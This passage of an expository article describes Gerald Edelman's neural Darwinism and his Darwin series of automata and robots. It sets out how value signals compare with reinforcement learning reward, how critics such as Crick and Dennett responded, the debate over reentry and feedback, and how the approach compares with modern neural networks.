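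Edelman also reported that no two versions of Darwin III behaved identically, although all tended toward behavior that their value systems favored. The theory predicts such differences, but ordinary neural networks with different random starting connection strengths usually differ too, so the finding is not strong evidence for selection.

### Value and reward

Edelman insisted that value is neither an instruction nor a measure of error that an outside observer supplies. The value network for the eye responds to light at the center of view but contains no description of how to move the eye to bring light there. This is clearly not instruction in the immunologists' sense, because the signal does not determine the form of the movement.

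Value also differs from the error signals used to train many neural networks in the 1980s. Saxon describes a simulated arm by Michael Kuperstein that learned to reach for a cylinder. Its program compared the network's arm position with the correct one and changed the connections by a fraction of the difference. Such an error shows which way to correct a movement and by how much. Darwin III had no correct joint angles to compare with its own, and one value signal served all the modifiable connections in a motor system. According to Edelman and Reeke, that signal indicates only the relative success of past behavior.

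But reward in reinforcement learning has the same properties. In that branch of AI, a program tries actions, receives a single number that rates the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high numbers. Its researchers also use decaying traces, called eligibility traces, to credit earlier actions. The references listed with Edelman and Reeke's patent include work by Andrew Barto, a founder of the field, on training layered networks without sending errors backward through them.

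The remaining difference is where the signal comes from. Edelman located value inside the animal, in structures shaped by evolution, whereas a reinforcement learning program usually gets its reward from the programmer. In a simulation this difference is small, because the programmer also designs the value network. The patent gives the distance between hand and object as an example of a quantity from which the program can calculate value. That distance is an error in the everyday sense, although it is a single number and does not show which joint to move. The patent also suggests what an engineer would call a cost function, lowering value in proportion to the energy a movement uses, so that the arm would find efficient ways to reach.

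Members of Edelman's group soon examined this link. In *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994) simulated an automaton that learned to turn its eye to a visual stimulus. Learning improved when they also made the connections into the value system changeable, so that a cue with no value of its own could acquire some. They also used second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns about one cue from its pairing with another that already predicts something good. The model learned to discriminate between sounds without direct reward, and even when a slight penalty followed.

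Acquired value removes a limitation of Darwin III. A fixed value system can reinforce an action only if a good result follows before the trace decays. If an earlier cue can also produce a value signal, learning can work back from the result through a longer sequence of actions. Reinforcement learning programs do this by estimating how much reward each situation will eventually lead to. Friston and colleagues discussed how such models relate to their own.

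Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist who worked at Edelman's institute in the early 1990s, later recalled that the comparison was unwelcome there. In *The history of the future of the Bayesian brain* (2012), which he admits contains anecdotes that "may or may not be true," Friston recalls telling a group meeting that value learning had formal links to dynamic programming, a mathematical method for finding the best sequence of decisions and the basis for much of reinforcement learning. Edelman, who called an excessive taste for formalism "mathematosis," sent him to the library for six months to read Darwin and other biologists. The 1994 paper followed, with all the mathematics in an appendix. Friston also recalls that Read Montague, his predecessor at the institute, had worked on theories of value there. Montague later published influential work with Peter Dayan and others that linked value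 learning to the firing of cells that release dopamine, one of the chemicals that the brain distributes widely.

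## How the automata were received as an alternative to AI

Edelman and his colleagues presented selection both as a theory of the brain and as an alternative to the AI of their day. Most AI programs of the early 1980s were symbolic, meaning that they stored facts as symbols, such as "bird" or "left of", and applied rules that a programmer had written. In a 1988 essay, *Real Brains and Artificial Intelligence*, Reeke and Edelman objected that the programmer had also supplied the categories. A program that reasons about birds starts with the category "bird", whereas a pigeon or an infant has to form its own categories.

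Connectionist networks were a closer rival because, like the automata, they consist of simple units and learn through changes in the strengths of the connections between them. Reeke and Edelman objected that a teacher had to supply the correct answers, which the program used to work out the network's errors. As Oliver Sacks wrote in The New York Review of Books, these networks are always told what to do, "even if they are not instructed how to do it."

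In 1993, Edelman added that connectionist models store information in individual connections between single neurons, whereas in his theory signals select whole populations of synapses. This difference is hard to find in Darwin III, whose learning rule changes one connection at a time. The complaint that connectionist models needed teachers was also too broad, since some networks of the time, such as Stephen Grossberg's, learned to sort patterns without labels.

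### Sympathetic readers

The New York Review of Books published an early, admiring review of *Neural Darwinism* in February 1988. The reviewer, who had once proposed a similar account of learning in the octopus, thought the theory made sense of features that engineers would find wasteful, such as the death of up to 70 percent of nerve cells during development. The reviewer also believed that real brains contain the groups and maps the models simulated, though the models did not prove that the nervous system works by selection. The reviewer was less sure that systems built from random elements could replace robots that use precise algorithms, and suspected that the best systems would not start from complete randomness. Human infants, for example, are born able to recognize speech sounds.

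Sacks's patients and an injury of his own drew him to the theory. After he damaged a nerve in his leg, the leg felt for two weeks as if it belonged to someone else. He thought Edelman's account of maps that depend on continual use could explain this, and that classical neurology could not. He also pointed to work by Esther Thelen, a psychologist who studied how infants learn to reach. The infants she studied began with many different patterns of movement, and over several months each settled on a solution that suited its own body. Darwin III learned to reach in much the same way. But Thelen had no direct evidence about the neurons involved, and any system that learns by trial and error begins with varied attempts. Sacks conceded that nobody could yet prove the theory.

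AI researchers also paid attention to Edelman's work, and William Clancey treated it as a resource for AI, although Edelman had offered it as a replacement. Clancey's *The Biology of Consciousness* (1993), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed Edelman's popular book *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* together with one by the physician and historian Israel Rosenfield. Clancey favored situated cognition, the view that thinking arises from a person's interaction with their surroundings rather than from manipulating stored descriptions. He thought the two books supported this view and could give neural networks a firmer basis in biology. He also suggested that the long-standing arguments against symbolic AI by critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus might seem less nonsensical to his colleagues if put in terms of neurons.

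### Whether the automata escaped computation

Edelman wrote that a collection of neurons no more computes an algorithm than lions and antelopes compute the equations that describe their numbers. Patton and Parisi replied that the same is true of a computer, whose circuits only switch electrical impulses. People describe a computer with algorithms because that explains what the switching achieves, and computational neuroscientists do the same for the brain, without having to find an algorithm inside either one. They added that if a computer model can embody part of Edelman's theory, that part can be stated as an algorithm, since otherwise nobody could have written the program.

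Patton and Parisi thought Edelman had found a gap in computational neuroscience. David Marr, whose work on vision was Edelman's main target, had asked what the brain must calculate to see a world of solid surfaces, but not where it gets its methods of calculation. Edelman's learning rules offer an answer because they contain no information about the task. But Patton and Parisi also found a gap in Edelman's theory, which said little about geometry. When a frog turns toward its prey, for example, there is evidence of a stage between the visual map and the movement that encodes the prey's position in neither the coordinates of the eye nor those of the movement. It is not clear how selection among groups of neurons would produce such a stage.

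The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1992) was harsher in *Review of Varela et al. & Edelman*. He wrote that Edelman cited the use of pseudorandom numbers to deny that his simulations were algorithms, and called this a confusion. Dennett was right on this point, because a pseudorandom number generator is itself an algorithm, and a program that starts the generator from the same number will repeat the same run exactly. Dennett also argued that Edelman's charges against connectionism applied either to its earliest and simplest models or to Edelman's own. He thought other models that used selection inside the brain, including some Edelman never mentioned, could do considerably more. He knew of nobody who had ever held the view that the world is a computer tape full of ready-made categories.

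Dennett concluded that Edelman was, in spite of himself, a practitioner of "strong AI," the view that a suitable program would have a mind. But Edelman could use a simulation to test his theory without holding that view, just as meteorologists simulate storms without believing that storms are computers. Dennett's charge is stronger if the simulated brain is supposed to have the abilities of a real one, and Edelman's *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* included a chapter on whether people could build a conscious artifact.

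### Neuronal groups and the word "selection"

Neuroscientists were more concerned with whether the theory was true of brains. Horace Barlow, a British physiologist who studied vision, reviewed *Neural Darwinism* for *Nature*. Edelman had defined a cortical group as a set of connected cells with the same receptive field, meaning that they respond to the same part of the world in the same way. According to Patton and Parisi, Barlow objected that no experiment had found this in the visual cortex. When Patton or Parisi asked Edelman about the objection, he said he had meant that the fields were similar. Barlow also asked what an animal would gain if a group of cells that all do the same job recruited more cells whenever it was active.

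Francis Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA before turning to neuroscience, published his criticism in 1989 under the title *Neural Edelmanism*. He also criticized Edelman's book in a talk in San Diego. According to The Scientist's *University Briefs*, he granted that the book contained "a number of sensible remarks and good ideas" but warned listeners not to conclude that all of it was good.

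*Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) quotes Crick's main arguments. Crick accepted that experience can select synapses by strengthening some of them, but pointed out that this would describe almost every theory of neural networks. He could find no worthwhile analogy between natural selection and the developing brain. He also examined a simulation of the touch area of the cortex by Edelman's group. The simulation began with a confused mass of connections and ended with fairly distinct groups. Since the groups had not existed at the start, Crick thought experience could not have selected them, and he suggested the term "group formation" instead.

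Edelman answered that his critics misunderstood selection, and cited the evolutionary biologist Richard Michod, who had come to the opposite conclusion from Crick. In Michod's analogy, differences in how well organisms suit their environment lead to differences in reproductive success, which change the frequencies of genotypes. Similarly, neuronal groups with different connections differ in their first response to a stimulus, which changes their chances of responding again, so the analogy works only if responding again is equivalent to having offspring.

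As evidence that groups exist, Edelman cited Gray and Singer's recordings, which showed that neighboring cells in the visual cortex of cats oscillated in step. When the cats saw two objects at once, each object produced a separate pattern of synchrony. He also cited anatomy, such as the patches of visual cortex in which cells favor one eye. These findings contradict the claim that neighboring cells act independently, but they do not resolve Crick's objection, because cells can fire together for a moment without forming a lasting unit that competes with others and grows stronger when it succeeds. Edelman also described groups as dynamic, with borders that shift as synapses change, which made it even harder to say what observation would count against them.

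### Reentry and feedback

Edelman insisted that reentry is distinct from feedback. A thermostat uses feedback in his sense. It compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. It has a defined input and output, a target, and a single channel for its signal. Reentry uses many channels running in both directions between neural maps, and neither map holds a correct value for the other. The exchange can also produce responses that neither map would produce alone.

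Edelman's group tested this in simulations of the visual cortex. When they showed one model a long moving bar, cells that responded to distant parts of the bar fired in synchrony. When they replaced it with two short, aligned bars moving at the same speed with a gap between them, the distant cells no longer fired in synchrony. Related models could separate a figure from a background of identical texture moving in another direction. In these models, synchrony disappeared when the researchers disrupted the reentrant connections.

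The science journalist John Horgan reported that Dennett considered the model a neural network and reentry a form of feedback, but Dennett's review does not mention feedback. In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett objected instead that nobody would know what reentrant circuits could do until someone built them into a complete model of a mind, as detailed as the AI systems ACT* and Soar, and tested it. Fehlinger (2000) quotes this objection at length in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (5 of 6)*, and also quotes Crick's warning that in the brain "it is difficult to find a pathway that is not reentrant." If almost every pathway is reentrant, reentry cannot by itself explain why some brain activity has special properties.

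The dispute over whether reentry is feedback depends on how "feedback" is defined. Engineers often use the word for any loop through which a system's output comes back to affect it, with or without a target, and reentry fits that definition. Metapsychology's review of *Wider than the Sky*, one of Edelman's later books, made a similar point about systems theory. Edelman's narrower definition distinguishes reentry from a thermostat, but not from the connectionist networks of the 1980s that had two-way connections, such as John Hopfield's.

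### Selection without copying

Fernando and colleagues thought Edelman, Crick and Michod had all misunderstood what makes a process Darwinian. They began with an equation that George Price devised to describe selection of any kind:

*w̄* · Δ*z̄* = cov(*w<sub>i</sub>*, *z<sub>i</sub>*) + E(*w<sub>i</sub>* · Δ*z<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is some trait of item *i*, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the item's success, and a bar marks an average. The covariance measures how much success and the trait vary together. The last term covers changes in the items themselves.

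As an invented example, suppose four neuronal groups respond to stripes with strengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, an average of 0.5. Experience then halves the influence of the two weaker groups and multiplies that of the two stronger ones by 1.5, which raises the average weighted by influence to 0.6. In Price's equation, the covariance is 0.1, which accounts for the whole change, and the last term is zero because no group has changed its response. This is selection in Price's sense, although no group has copied itself. Crick's complaint about the touch simulation concerns the last term, which is large where groups are still forming, so that selection among groups explains less of the result.

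But Price meant his equation to cover any kind of selection, even choosing a radio station by turning a dial. For Darwinian evolution, Fernando and colleagues required units that multiply, pass on their traits, and vary in ways that their descendants inherit. Neuronal groups do not multiply, so they concluded that Edelman's theory was selectionist and that "neural Darwinism" was the wrong name for it.

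Edelman had already acknowledged in 1993 that experiential selection works by differential amplification, not reproduction. Fernando and colleagues argued that this difference is more than a matter of naming, because copying makes a search more powerful. A protein chain of 100 amino acids can have about 10<sup>130</sup> different sequences, far more than anyone could make and test. They cited estimates that a random library needs at least a billion RNA molecules, and probably ten times as many, for an even chance of containing one that performs a simple function. In simulations with mutation and selection, 10,000 molecules typically found their target in about 100 generations. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different tasks, but it shows what a system loses if it can only choose from its original stock. Darwin I had this limitation, but Darwin III partly overcame it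 by varying its movements.

Fernando and colleagues then proposed ways the brain might copy patterns of connection or activity from one group of neurons to another. They admitted that identifying such copying in real brains remained a challenge.

### Darwin IV and the conscious artifact

Darwin IV, which Edelman's group described in 1992, operated in a real environment. A supercomputer simulated its nervous system and exchanged signals with NOMAD, a wheeled robot one meter high with a camera for an eye and a snout with an electromagnet for picking up blocks. Edelman reported that Darwin IV learned to follow a light along a random path and to carry colored blocks to a home position. Contact through the conductive snout produced a value signal, and after a series of contacts the robot learned to sort blocks by how much light they reflected, wherever they lay. When the researchers cut or interfered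 with the value circuits, the behavior did not occur. Sacks, who watched the robot, recalled that it moved so slowly that only time-lapse photography made it look like a living creature.

Moving to a real environment dealt with part of the problem Edelman had admitted in Darwin III, since his group no longer simulated the world along with the brain. But they still chose the blocks, built in the reflexes, and decided which contacts had value.

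Edelman called the later robots brain-based devices. In the 2005 interview *Brain based device*, he contrasted them with the robots of the "artificial intelligentsia", who relied on logical programs and feedback circuits. Edelman (2007) used two of them, Darwin VII and Darwin X, to show how such devices differ from programmed robots. Researchers at the institute also gave robots a simulated hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and had them find their way through mazes.

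*Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact* (Krichmar, 2021) reproduces an outline that Krichmar wrote down at a 2006 meeting at Edelman's institute. Edelman told the group that it was time to build a conscious artifact and, without notes, listed ten steps. The first were reentry, a model of the cortex and thalamus, value systems and a body, followed by motor control, generalization, communication, thought and language. The last step was "kindergarten", because Edelman thought such a machine would need a teacher and a history of its own. Krichmar cautioned that his memory of the meeting might be faulty, and judged that nobody had adequately completed any of the steps by 2021.

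### Where the approach stands

Few AI researchers adopted synthetic neural modeling. Its influence is clearest in neurorobotics, which uses models of nervous systems to control robots. Krichmar left Edelman's institute for the University of California, Irvine, in 2008 and made value systems a main subject of his research there. Edelman and other colleagues continued to work on the conscious artifact. One of their robots performed a mental rotation task, which requires imagining an object turning, by using visual sequences it had learned.

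Meanwhile, networks that learn by error correction became the basis of the leading AI systems. Their success counts against several arguments for selection as a way to build machines. Sacks wrote in 1993 that computers needed unambiguous definitions and so could not recognize the endless variety of chairs as chairs. Neural networks now do this routinely without a programmer's definition. They usually start from random connection strengths, so variation is not fatal to a system that runs on a computer. They also search enormous ranges of settings without copying successful units, because the error is used to calculate which way to change each connection.

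The objection about teachers still partly applies to large language models. They learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text, and nobody has to label each example because the right answer is already in the text. But people wrote the text, so it also contains their categories, and an infant in Edelman's unlabeled world doesn't have that help at first.

The success of artificial neural networks does not show that brains learn by error correction. Backpropagation, the standard method, calculates a separate correction for each connection from the strengths of connections further along in the network, and neuroscientists have not established that the brain does anything equivalent. Crick, who criticized Edelman, also doubted that artificial neural networks were much like minds. The networks' success also leaves open whether neuronal groups exist as units of selection. To find out, researchers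 would have to follow many groups in a living brain while an animal learns, and see whether the groups that responded best at the start gain influence.
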